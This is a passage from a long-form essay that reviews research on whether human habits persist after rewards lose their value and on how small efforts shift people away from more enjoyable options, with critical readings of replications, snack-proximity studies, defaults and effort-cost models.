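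The results are also harder to interpret because participants rated their habits after eating, so someone who had just finished most of a box may have remembered eating popcorn more often. The researchers also excluded 31 people across the two experiments who had refused the popcorn or eaten none. If some of them left it because it looked or smelled stale, the exclusions removed people who were responding to its quality.

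No one seems to have published a direct replication of the study. The study probably shows that, at the cinema, frequent popcorn eaters will eat a good deal of popcorn they dislike. The stronger claim, that taste makes no difference to them there, needs a much larger experiment.

### Training a habit in the laboratory

Frequent popcorn eaters may differ from other people in many ways besides habit. A better-controlled test would train people in a new habit and vary only the length of training. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first successful test of this kind in 2009.

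Thirty-one participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos corn chips. A picture on the screen showed which snack was on offer, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. One group trained for a day and the other for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the keys. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it. Activity in the posterior putamen also increased with training. This part of the human striatum seems to correspond to the dorsolateral striatum in rats, which their habits depend on.

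Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times, with 304 people in total, to show that longer training produces habits. The last two attempts closely copied Tricomi's procedure, but without the scanner.

| What people responded for | People | Training compared | How the result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
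| To avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins began to cost points |
| M&Ms and Fritos (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| M&Ms and popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

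In all five experiments, people responded less when the result had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably make them less flexible. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = .062), but the group with the most practice was no less flexible than the group with the least. In New York, the three-day group had pressed an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, but both adjusted similarly to the change in value.

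In both replications of Tricomi's experiment, the data were nearly four times as likely if the length of training made no difference as if it did. This is moderate evidence against an effect, rather than just a failure to reach significance, but it doesn't rule out that weeks of training would have produced one.

De Wit and colleagues also found a detail in the instructions that could explain the original result. Tricomi's participants learned on the first day that they could stop pressing if they did not want any more of a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later and may have forgotten by then that stopping was allowed. In the two repeat experiments, participants were reminded of this every day.

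In Amsterdam, people with three days of training agreed more strongly than people with less training that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as willing to stop pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, also found that longer training made responses feel more automatic without making people less flexible. An action can therefore feel automatic while the person can still drop it as soon as it stops being worthwhile, which matters for Lally's median of 66 days because that figure rests on similar ratings.

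### Did the food really lose its appeal?

The next two attempts were larger, and Tricomi co-authored both. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues tested 306 people in four laboratories, using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They ran five separate samples, two in Pasadena and one each in Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. Longer training had no significant effect in any of them.

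Earlier attempts to repeat the experiment may have failed because none took place in a scanner, where the noise and stress might encourage people to act out of habit. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, therefore returned to the scanner with 123 people, about four times as many as in the original study. They again found no effect of training (p = .567). Activity in the putamen fell, although they had expected it to rise with training.

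On average, people in these studies responded sensibly to the loss of value, but individuals differed widely. Pool and colleagues found that 212 of their 306 participants hardly changed their pressing, while the other 94 changed it a lot. The proportions were similar after one day of training and after three. Gera and colleagues also found that most people hardly adjusted.

Pool and colleagues suggested that the task might create habits so quickly that most people had one after a single day, leaving longer training with nothing to add. In an unplanned analysis, they also found that longer training did seem to produce habits in people who were less anxious and worried. More anxious people hardly adjusted their behavior even after only one day of training. Gera and colleagues saw a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

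In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) doubted that habits could reach full strength in a day. If they could, people would constantly acquire rigid habits from very little repetition, even in situations that were about to change. They suspected that many participants had kept pressing because they still wanted the food.

If people keep working for a reward they wouldn't enjoy now, that isn't evidence of habit when they have another reason to work. Someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may keep pressing to earn more because he doesn't have to eat them right away and might want some later. He might also press because he thinks the experimenter wants a high score, or because there is nothing else to do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite an experiment in which smokers who had just smoked as much as they wanted kept working for cigarettes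 because they knew they would want to smoke again.

The team therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. They trained 107 students in Málaga for either one or three days, then announced that one of the two treasures would now reduce the students' earnings. The students therefore had a clear reason to stop collecting that treasure, without any incentive to stock up on it.

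Longer training again had no effect. Of the 107 participants, 71 adjusted strongly, and most of the other 36 still adjusted to some extent. Strong adjustment was more common in the three-day group (40 of 52) than in the one-day group (31 of 55), but it should have been less common if repetition had been building a habit. The researchers suggest that people with more training understood the task better. They also found no link between anxiety and how much people adjusted.

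Within the group, people who still rated the devalued treasure as relatively pleasant adjusted less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same relationship when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. People whose liking for the snack had fallen less were less likely to cut back on pressing for it, but how much their hunger had fallen made no difference.

This explanation is plausible, but it probably does not account for everyone. The correlations were modest (0.32 in the new data, 0.20 and 0.28 in the old), so most of the variation between people has some other source. The reanalysis was not part of the registered plan. The new experiment also had no comparison group that used food, so the use of money, the explicit announcement, or both could explain why fewer people were unresponsive.

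The labels are also unreliable. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues noticed that some participants counted as insensitive even though they had completely stopped pressing for the devalued treasure. These people had pressed so slowly during training that stopping barely changed their score.

Everyday activities usually lose their appeal the way the snacks did. A website, for example, gets a little duller each week, without an announcement that there will now be a charge for visiting it. The experiment in Málaga shows that a few days of training do not stop people from responding to a large, obvious loss. It is weaker evidence about whether they respond to a small, gradual one, which is more often how people end up doing something they no longer enjoy.

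Other laboratory tests have had similar trouble. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019), five times as much training did not make people more likely to continue an avoidance response after it had become pointless. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports a failed attempt with a different method, which weakens the connection between the action and the reward instead of making the reward less attractive. It points out that when responding takes no effort, it is sensible to continue as long as this improves the chance of a reward even slightly. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so this could explain much of what looks like habit in these experiments.

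At least one study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), reports success in creating habits in the laboratory. It argues that other attempts failed because they squeezed training into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar room, whereas everyday habits develop over weeks or months in familiar surroundings. If that is right, the failures show that habits are hard to create in a laboratory, but provide little evidence about how strong habits are at home.

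### Tests under time pressure

Another possibility is that longer training did strengthen habits in these experiments, but people had enough time to override them. Someone whose finger moves towards the wrong key can still stop before pressing it. In Hardwick and colleagues' (2019) experiment on swapped keys, people with more practice pressed the old key more often only when they had very little time to respond.

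The method controls how long people have to prepare a response. They hear four evenly spaced tones and have to respond exactly on the fourth. The experimenters vary when the picture appears, so people have anywhere from a fraction of a second to more than a second to choose a key. Several later studies have replicated the finding that old responses intrude when time is short. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar effect of practice with a different task. People with more training leaned towards the more practised behaviour when they responded after about half a second to one second, but this bias had largely gone after two and a half to three seconds.

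This is the best laboratory evidence that repetition strengthens the link between a cue and an action in people. But Hardwick's experiment had little to do with enjoyment, because the old key became incorrect while the reason for pressing keys stayed the same. Researchers had to combine time pressure with outcome devaluation to find out whether people also repeat an action when they no longer want its result.

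In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) did this and compared the results with a version of Hardwick's test. Participants played a character called Sam, who likes being in nature and meeting people. Four coloured buildings stood for organisations that Sam could contact by phone or by bicycle, and participants learned which method worked for each building. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either a landscape or a face. Participants completed 1,440 practice trials over six days.

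On the seventh day, 29 people took the devaluation test. They learned that Sam was now bored with either nature or people, and that they should not respond to the two buildings that led to it. Another 28 people took the remapping test, in which two buildings had switched from phone to bicycle or the reverse. Both groups had to respond in time with a tone, after seeing the building for 0.2 to 1.4 seconds.

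The results of the remapping test matched Hardwick's. With less than half a second to prepare, people chose correctly on 89% of trials for unchanged buildings but only 64% for changed ones. With more time, they used the old method up to 28 percentage points less often.

In the devaluation test, by contrast, people correctly held back on about 83% of the trials where Sam no longer wanted the result, even with less than half a second to respond. They responded slightly more often on these trials when they had longer to think, but much of this increase came from two participants who seemed to be doing the opposite of the instructions.

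People in a hurry may hold back from everything, however, which would hide a habit. To allow for this, Rafei and colleagues calculated a habit index:

Habit index = 1 − [P(press | valued) − P(press | devalued)]

The index is 1 minus the difference between the proportions of valued and devalued trials on which people responded. It is 0 for someone who always responds for the result they still want and never for the other, and 1 for someone who responds equally often for both. When people had less than half a second to respond, they did so on about 79% of valued trials and 17% of devalued ones, which gives an index of about 0.38. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, the index was about 0.32. A similar index for the remapping test fell from 0.50 to about 0.10 over the same range.

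Time pressure therefore had a large effect on whether people chose the old action instead of a new one, but only a small effect on whether they could refrain from acting. Rafei and colleagues think the two tests make different demands. In the remapping test, people must respond, and the old response competes with a new one. In the devaluation test, the right answer is to do nothing, and people may find it easier to hold back than to switch. Rafei and colleagues cite Yue Du and Adrian Haith, who also compared these two kinds of error and found that extra practice made it harder to withhold a response only when it relied on associations people already had before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

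Forgetting also affected performance in the devaluation test. At the start, participants could say which building led to which result 93% of the time, but after six days of practice this had fallen to 79%. Those who remembered less well tended to have a higher habit index when the researchers left out the two unusual participants. A person who has forgotten that the blue building leads to landscapes wouldn't know to avoid it when Sam is tired of landscapes. People may lose track of results because a habit is taking over, but the mistake that follows looks the same as one caused by ordinary forgetting.

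The groups in this comparison were small and separate, and everyone had the same amount of training, so the experiment can't show that training caused the errors. Rafei and colleagues also did not check whether participants now found the unwanted result less attractive. They may not have, since most people are unlikely to care much whether an imaginary character is bored with landscapes.

If these findings carry over to daily life, they may help explain why someone opens a dull website, but not why he stays on it for half an hour, because most of the effect of practice disappears within one to three seconds in the laboratory. Something else has to keep him there, such as a series of new cues, the effort of getting up, or some remaining interest in the next post.

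### Whether habits serve goals

Some psychologists doubt that these experiments have found habits in the strict sense. Jan De Houwer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the evidence for habits in humans may be overestimated. In many experiments, every correct response earns points, so participants only need to learn which key is correct. They have no reason to notice that one key produces a picture of a coconut and another a picture of a banana. When the experimenter later declares coconuts worthless, someone who keeps pressing the coconut key may still have the goal of earning points and not know that the key no longer earns them.

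Watson and colleagues designed a task to meet this objection. Participants collected ice creams from passing vans and scooters. Before each block, they learned which two of the four ice creams would earn points and which two would lose points. These values changed from block to block, so participants had to learn what each vehicle carried. In the final test, some vehicles that people had usually responded to carried ice creams that now lost points, and some they had usually ignored carried ice creams that now earned points. People made more mistakes with these vehicles than with those that called for their usual response.

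People can therefore know what an action produces, know that they don't want it, and still do it when rushed, so ignorance of the results does not fully explain these mistakes. If the mistakes came from habit, one would most expect repetition to increase them, but seeing some vehicles more often than others did not.

De Houwer has also worked with Eike Buabang and others on a goal-directed explanation for slips under time pressure, in which people who have to act quickly rely on old information about which action works. Someone who turns towards his former office would still be trying to get to work, but relying on old information about where it is. Such a slip is hard to distinguish from a habit, because in both cases practice makes the old action come to mind sooner.

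The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski goes further and argues that goals drive habitual behaviour in general. Practice may allow a goal to trigger an action quickly and without conscious thought, but the action still serves the goal. An action that continues after one of its benefits has disappeared may serve another. The popcorn study hints at this, since frequent popcorn eaters were more likely than others to choose descriptions of eating popcorn such as "part of the movie experience". Stale popcorn may serve that purpose almost as well as fresh popcorn, even though it tastes bad.

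Wood argues that habits and goals are separate influences that can work together or compete. A goal usually starts the repetition, but the cue can later trigger the action with little influence from the goal. She and Neal cite an experiment with regular runners. Showing them words for the places where they ran, too briefly for them to notice, brought running to mind, but showing them words for their reasons for running did not. They also cite studies of people who move house. Habits tend to continue in the old surroundings whatever people intend, whereas in a new place people act more in line with their goals.

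If people in the second popcorn experiment ate stale popcorn because it was part of going to the cinema, that reason applied just as much when they ate with the other hand. Yet with the other hand, people with strong habits seemed to become sensitive to the taste. Neal and Wood also found no sign that changing hands had altered how people thought about eating popcorn or how much attention they paid to the trailers. This favours the habit explanation, but the result was only marginal. Effort could also explain it, because eating with the wrong hand is awkward. Someone may be willing to eat bad popcorn when it takes no effort, but stop when each mouthful takes a little more.

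A goal-based explanation also becomes too flexible if any continued action counts as evidence of some further goal, because then no experiment could show a habit. The explanation is more useful when researchers name the goal in advance and predict what would happen if people could satisfy it another way. For example, if people eat stale popcorn to keep their hands busy, they should eat less when given something else to hold. If the cinema triggers the eating directly, holding something should make little difference as long as the hand they usually eat with is free.

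Both explanations can account for people doing things they don't enjoy, but they imply different remedies. Someone who browses a dull website to relieve boredom needs a better way to relieve it, whereas someone who opens it because sitting on the sofa prompts him to may do better to change where he sits or keeps his phone.

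## How effort reduces the pull of more enjoyable options

Moving the phone to another room removes a cue, but it also means the man on the sofa has to get up to browse. That could matter even to someone with no browsing habit, because effort makes rewards less attractive. This effort discounting would also explain why Alexander left his book in the living room, but only if a ten-second walk can remove much of the book's appeal. That depends on how steeply value falls over the first small amounts of effort.

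### Four possible curves

Let R be how attractive a reward is when it takes no work, E the effort it takes, and V how attractive it is once the person has allowed for that effort. The constant k measures how much the person minds effort. Of the five curves that Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2020) list in *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, three are simple:

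Linear: V = R − kE

Parabolic: V = R − kE²

Hyperbolic: V = R / (1 + kE)

On the linear curve, every unit of effort takes away the same amount of value. On the parabolic curve, the first units take away almost none and later ones take away a lot. On the hyperbolic curve, the first units take away the most. This curve comes from research on how rewards lose value with delay.

Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, proposed an S-shaped curve:

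V = R × [1 − (1/(1 + e^(−k(E − p))) − 1/(1 + e^(kp))) × (1 + e^(−kp))]

As effort increases, value stays almost flat, drops steeply around a turning point p, and then levels off towards zero. The parameter k sets how steep the drop is. The terms without E only make V equal R when there is no effort.

Suppose the book has an attractiveness of 10 and the website 7.5, and the website takes no effort. Effort runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most the person can manage. Each curve uses a value of k that makes the book worth 2 at maximum effort, so that the curves are comparable. That value is 8 for the linear and parabolic curves, 4 for the hyperbolic curve, and 10 for the S-shaped curve, which also has p set to 0.86.

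| Curve | Book at no effort | At a tenth of maximum | At half of maximum | At maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Parabolic | 10 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| S-shaped | 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 2.0 |

If fetching the book takes a tenth of maximum effort, the person chooses the website under the hyperbolic curve but gets the book under the other three.

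### Measuring how much people mind effort

Researchers estimate k by having people choose between a small reward that takes little effort and a larger one that takes more. In one of Klein-Flügge's experiments, 14 people chose between a fixed sum for no effort and a varying sum for squeezing a grip device for 12 seconds. The required force ranged from 15% to 100% of each person's maximum. The experimenters adjusted the varying sum until the person was equally likely to choose either option.

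Suppose someone is indifferent between £2 for no effort and £2.50 for squeezing at half strength. The effort reduces the value of £2.50 to £2. On the linear curve, 2 = 2.5 − 0.5k, so k is 1. The same choice gives a k of 2 on the parabolic curve and 0.5 on the hyperbolic one, so it can't show which curve is right. A choice at full strength can distinguish the parabolic curve from the other two. To give up the effortless £2, the person should want £4 if the curve is parabolic, but only £3 if it is linear or hyperbolic. Changing the size of the reward can then distinguish the linear curve from the hyperbolic one. If the effortless option pays 40p, the person should want 90p for squeezing at half strength on the linear curve and 50p on the hyperbolic one.

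Effort usually takes time, so people who avoid it may be avoiding the delay instead. Klein-Flügge and colleagues controlled for this by making people who chose the effortless option wait 12 seconds too. Many other researchers have not controlled for time. In *Physical effort and task errors influence the choice for cognitive offloading*, Aust, Weis and Kunde (2025) give the examples of experiments that compared one mouse click with several, or a fast mouse with a slow one.

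Their own experiment varied force without adding much time. People decided whether two patterns, one of them rotated, were the same or mirror images. They could rotate the pattern in their heads or turn it on the screen with a knob, which was sometimes stiff. The instructions were to use whichever method was faster and more accurate, and a stiff knob shouldn't take longer to turn. Both physical and mental effort still affected which method people chose.

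### Avoiding mental effort

In 2010, Wouter Kool, Joseph McGuire and two colleagues published six experiments on whether people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work. In the best-known version, called the demand selection task, participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. Each card showed a number, and participants judged either whether it was odd or even or whether it was above or below five, depending on its colour. The task usually changed from card to card in one deck and usually stayed the same in the other. On average, participants came to prefer the deck with fewer changes, whether or not they had noticed the difference. Wanting to avoid mistakes or finish sooner did not fully explain this preference.

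In 2013, Andrew Westbrook, Daria Kester and Todd Braver measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. Participants watched a series of items and indicated when the current one matched the one a certain number of places back, a task that gets harder as that number increases. After trying several levels, they chose between repeating the easiest level for less money and a harder level for more. Someone who finds $1.40 for the easiest level as good as $2 for a harder one would give up 60 cents to avoid the added difficulty. This amount rose with difficulty and was larger for older adults than for younger adults.

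People who strongly dislike physical effort do not necessarily dislike cognitive effort, or vice versa. *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes* reports only weak to moderate correlations between the two. For example, someone who happily walks across town for a film may still avoid a difficult book.

### Dopamine and the willingness to work

John Salamone and his colleagues gave rats a choice like Alexander's. The rats could press a lever five times for a pellet they liked, or eat ordinary laboratory chow lying in the cage. Healthy rats worked for most of their food and ate little chow. When the researchers blocked dopamine with a low dose of haloperidol, or depleted it in the nucleus accumbens, the rats pressed much less and ate much more chow.

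The rats were still hungry, since they ate more of the free food, and they still preferred the pellets when both foods were free. But they would do less work for the pellets. In later experiments, losing dopamine made little difference when one press earned a pellet but reduced pressing sharply when a pellet took 16 or 64 presses. The loss seems to have increased k while leaving R much the same, as in the barrier experiment that Berridge and Robinson describe.

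These experiments show that effort can lead an animal to choose a different option from the one it would choose if none required effort. But they involve substantial work, such as pressing a lever 64 times for a pellet, so they are a poor model of why a healthy man won't walk to the next room.

### Small efforts in the laboratory

Alexander guessed in 2011 that effort discounting is hyperbolic, like delay discounting. If so, tiny obstacles would have a disproportionate effect, which would help explain ordinary procrastination. He acknowledged that very little research existed on the question at the time.

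Klein-Flügge and colleagues tested the idea by asking 23 people to make similar choices about effort on one day and delay on another. The effort was again a 12-second squeeze, and the delays ran up to 75 weeks. The S-shaped curve correctly predicted 84% of the choices about effort, and the hyperbolic curve 77%. For delay, both predicted 71%, but the hyperbolic curve did better in a statistical comparison that penalised the S-shaped curve for its extra parameter.

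In the average fitted curves, the first tenth of maximum force takes about a penny off the value of a £10 reward, while going from 60% to 70% of maximum force takes off about £2.40. Delay instead has its larger effect early, with the first seven and a half weeks taking off £3.27 and the last seven and a half only 15p.

The parabolic curve also fit the effort data much better than the hyperbolic one, so the results support the flat start more strongly than the exact shape. The experiment with adjusted sums supports the same conclusion without assuming a formula, since 10 of the 14 people discounted rewards little for small efforts and increasingly for large ones. The samples are small and squeezing a grip is only one kind of effort, but these results are direct evidence against Alexander's guess.

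His guess might still be right if small efforts put people off because of the time they take. The fitted delay curve gives this little support, since it implies that a ten-second wait would reduce the value of £10 by about a thousandth of a penny. But a curve for money that arrives weeks later may not apply to enjoyment that could begin within seconds, and people may give extra weight to whatever is available immediately.

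### Sweets on the desk and across the room

Alexander's main example of a small obstacle was a study by Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. As Alexander described it, secretaries ate five more sweets a day when the bowl was on their desk than when it was six feet away. *The office candy dish* (2006), the published study that best fits this description, found that 40 secretaries ate an average of only 1.8 more chocolates a day over four weeks when the bowl was on the desk than when it was two metres away. They also ate 2.2 more a day when the bowl was clear than when it was opaque. The figure of five may come from an earlier study by the same group.

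In 2018, Cornell found that Wansink had committed scientific misconduct, including falsifying data. By that September, journals had retracted 13 of his papers, according to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*, and more retractions followed. The candy-dish paper does not seem to have been retracted, since its PubMed record carried no retraction notice in June 2026, but the lack of a notice doesn't mean anyone has verified its data. Knowles, Brown and Aldrovandi removed a citation to the paper from the manuscript of *Exploring the roles of Physical Effort and Visual Salience* after a reviewer advised them to avoid Wansink's work where possible.

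Maas, de Ridder and colleagues (2012) independently tested the same idea in *Do distant foods decrease intake?*, placing a bowl of snacks 20, 70 or 140 centimetres from people. Across their two studies, about 76% of people took some when the bowl was near and 39% when it was farther away. People did not crave the snacks more when the bowl was farther away.

Hunter, Hollands and colleagues (2018) found a smaller effect in two larger, preregistered experiments, reported in *Effect of snack-food proximity on intake in general population samples*. Participants believed they were in a study of relaxation and personality. During a ten-minute break, the researcher left them alone with magazines and a bowl containing a kilogram of M&Ms, either 20 or 70 centimetres away. In the first experiment, with 159 people, 63% of those with the near bowl and 54% of those with the far one took some, but the difference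 was not significant. In the second, with 246 people, the difference was significant, at 71% and 58%.

Hunter and colleagues found a larger effect in the first experiment when they left out the 37 people who had moved the bowl (64% versus 39%), but that comparison is misleading because it excludes people who wanted the sweets enough to overcome the distance. Their figures imply that all 19 people who moved the far bowl ate from it, compared with 11 of the 18 who moved the near one. The results for everyone are a better guide, and they suggest that an extra 50 centimetres stops roughly one person in ten from taking any sweets.

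Distance did not affect how much people ate once they had started. In the first experiment, those who took M&Ms ate about 27 grams from the far bowl and 26 from the near one. This suggests that distance deterred people from starting. In experiments by Knowles and colleagues, however, people ate less of a snack when it was farther away. People also ate fewer brownies when the brownies were wrapped in film. Each brownie had to be unwrapped, whereas someone can pull a bowl closer once and then eat freely, but that doesn't explain why distance reduced the amount eaten in one laboratory and not in the other.

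The proximity effect looks real but modest. Birmingham City University's *Exploring the proximity effect* reports that it appeared in four of five laboratory studies. The effect is still larger than the grip experiments suggest it should be, since reaching an extra 50 centimetres takes very little of a healthy adult's strength. Knowles and colleagues also note that Maas found no further drop in eating between 70 and 140 centimetres. Alexander's hyperbolic curve predicts this pattern of a steep early fall followed by a flat stretch. But the groups were small, and the same pattern would appear if people simply ate more when they could pick up food without thinking than when they had to make a deliberate movement.

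### When two options are nearly equal

A small effort can change a choice when the options are close in value. Someone who is only slightly inclined to eat a sweet may not bother if he has to lean forward to reach it. Small rewards may also lose proportionally more of their value to effort. Klein-Flügge and colleagues found steeper discounting when the effortless option was worth 40p than when it was worth £2.

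Emily Liquin's *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports experiments in which participants had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. In the first experiment, which had 82 participants, 60 presses took about eight seconds longer than 15. Before pressing, people rated their curiosity on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.53 for answers that required 15 presses and 3.56 for those that required 60, and the data strongly favoured no effect on curiosity over an effect.

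In the second experiment, 86 people could skip the rest of an answer after seeing its first letter. They chose to continue for 49% of the easy answers and 41% of the hard ones. Curiosity mattered far more, as people continued on 5% of the questions they were least curious about and 83% of those they were most curious about. A third experiment replaced the key presses with word puzzles, and Liquin again found that effort affected people's decisions but not their curiosity.

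Effort reduced wanting as measured by people's choices, but not as measured by how much they said they wanted to know. This may resemble leaving a good book in the next room and not fetching it, despite still wanting to read it. The experiments don't show how much of the reluctance came from effort and how much from time, because 60 presses take longer than 15 and participants may have wanted to finish the study.

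R in the formulas stands for how attractive the book is at the moment of choice, not how enjoyable it would be. Alexander was enjoying his book much more than Reddit, but if he wanted it only slightly more than another page of Reddit, a small effort could be enough to keep him on Reddit. Effort would then add to a gap between wanting and liking that something else had started.

### Starting and switching

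Participants in the grip experiments were already sitting at the task with the device at hand. Alexander would have had to stop what he was doing, get up, walk over and begin something else, and the walk may have taken the least effort.

People also avoided switching in Kool's card experiment, where the judgements were equally easy in both decks and only the frequency of changes differed. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, found signs that even changing how hard one works at a single task has a cost. People judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, and a cue told them whether a correct answer would earn 1p or 5p. The higher reward did not improve their accuracy when the cue applied only to the next trial, but it did when the cue applied to six trials in a row, mainly on easy trials. A colour-naming task gave a similar result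 for speed.

Kukkonen and colleagues conclude that people ignored the cues when using them would have meant constantly readjusting their effort. The evidence is only suggestive because different people took part in the short-cue and long-cue dot experiments, and the difference in accuracy between them was small. The longer cues also stayed on screen for four seconds instead of one, which gave people more time to take them in.

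A fixed cost of switching would explain why small obstacles matter even though people barely discount small amounts of force. The length of the obstacle would also matter fairly little, so a ten-second walk might put someone off nearly as much as a thirty-second one. Moving the book to the armrest would remove the walk but not the switch, so it might help less than expected. No one seems to have tested this by varying the size of an obstacle and the need to switch separately.

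### Noticing the better option

An obstacle can also put an option out of sight. Alexander's book was in another room, while the next Reddit post was in front of him. That could affect his choice even if getting the book took no effort, since people can't choose something that doesn't come to mind.

Visibility does not explain Hunter's results. People rated the M&Ms as equally noticeable at both distances, but said the far ones took more effort to get. In Knowles' second experiment, people ate similar amounts of colourful and plain brown M&Ms, although those who found the sweets more eye-catching ate more. That correlation is hard to interpret, because people who like a snack may both notice it more and eat more of it. Knowles and colleagues also describe a study in which people ate more apple slices from a clear container than from an opaque one, but the container made no difference for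 carrot sticks. Seeing food probably encourages people to eat it only if they already find it somewhat appealing.

### What happens if one does nothing

A default option is what a person gets by not choosing. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea described a well-known example in 2001. A large American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, though they could easily opt out. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had joined when they had to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had picked for them.

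Filling in a form takes little effort compared with the value of a pension, yet this small obstacle had a large effect. Effort is only one possible reason. Employees may have taken the default as advice, or come to see it as something they already had and would lose by opting out. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and three colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect that varied widely between studies. Defaults worked better when people could take them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs, which would not be expected if defaults only saved effort.

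Staying on Reddit is Alexander's default, though nobody recommends it. If he does nothing, he sees the next post, while reading the book requires a decision. Browsing is like the company's pension plan in this respect, except that an employee makes the choice once and may never think about it again, while a person browsing has a new chance to stop every few seconds.

### The effort of choosing

Deciding what to do also takes effort. If this effort were the main thing keeping people from more enjoyable options, making the decision easier should lead them to choose better. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with film posters in *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*. Participants rated the posters and later picked one from a set of 6 to 24, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity.

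In the first experiment, 17 people chose from sets of either posters they had rated highly or posters they had rated poorly. They decided faster with the highly rated posters (5.9 seconds versus 7.4) and looked at fewer of them (69% versus 81%). Their choices from these sets also fell further short of the best-rated poster, especially when the set was large. Seo and colleagues conclude that people made less effort because the decision was easier, and chose worse as a result.

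However, the evidence for worse choices is weak. Ratings varied more than twice as much within the attractive sets (a standard deviation of 1.07, compared with 0.41), so someone who chose equally carelessly from both kinds of set would fall further short of the best poster in the attractive ones. Settling quickly is also sensible when every option is good.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using sets with similar ratings. Twenty-eight people chose either from sets built around posters they had bookmarked earlier or from sets without bookmarks. With bookmarks they again decided faster (5.5 seconds versus 6.3) and looked at fewer posters, but their choices were neither better nor worse. They enjoyed choosing more and were more satisfied, but also reported less confidence and more regret. A shortlist of evening activities may therefore make choosing easier without making people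 more likely to pick the one they would enjoy most.

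## Why effort feels costly, and why people sometimes seek it

Climbing stairs uses energy and tires the muscles, so it makes sense that people avoid it unless they gain something from it. It is less obvious why concentrating feels unpleasant. Reading a difficult book on the sofa takes about as much physical work as browsing on a phone, yet it feels much harder.

If effort feels bad, avoiding it isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who skips a book because concentrating would bother him more than the story would please him is acting on what he likes. Effort makes wanting differ from liking only if it affects people's choices more than it affects their experience, or if people want effort for some reason other than enjoyment.

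### What else the mind could be doing

Some mental processes, such as those behind planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) propose that the feeling of effort is how people experience an ongoing comparison between the present task and its alternatives, and that this feeling motivates them to put less of their limited capacity into the task.

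The same task should therefore feel harder when there is something better to do. A book may feel like more work with a phone within reach than on a train without a signal. *Feeling the force* explains two further predictions. A hard task has a higher opportunity cost than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming, which is pleasant and always available. And if the reward for a long task is fixed, the balance between cost and reward gets worse over time, so people should gradually withdraw effort even though they haven't run out of anything.

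### The expected value of control

A person also has to decide how hard to concentrate. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013) treat this decision as a calculation in *The expected value of control*. They use "control" to mean the mental processes people need to pursue a goal when distractions or habits compete with it. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Naming the colour takes control because reading the word is automatic.

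Shenhav and colleagues describe control as a signal with an identity (which task to do) and an intensity (how strongly to focus on it). The expected value of a signal is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ [Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ)] − Cost(signal)

The state is the current situation, including the task's difficulty and the person's motivation. Pr is the probability of each possible outcome, such as a correct answer or an error, if the person applies that signal in that state. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, adds the results, and subtracts the signal's cost, which rises with intensity. The person then picks the signal with the highest total.

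Suppose a reader benefits from a chapter only if he follows it. The table gives made-up costs and probabilities of following the chapter for three levels of concentration, along with the resulting EVC if following it is worth 10 or 20.

| Concentration | Chance of following | Cost | EVC if worth 10 | EVC if worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| High | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

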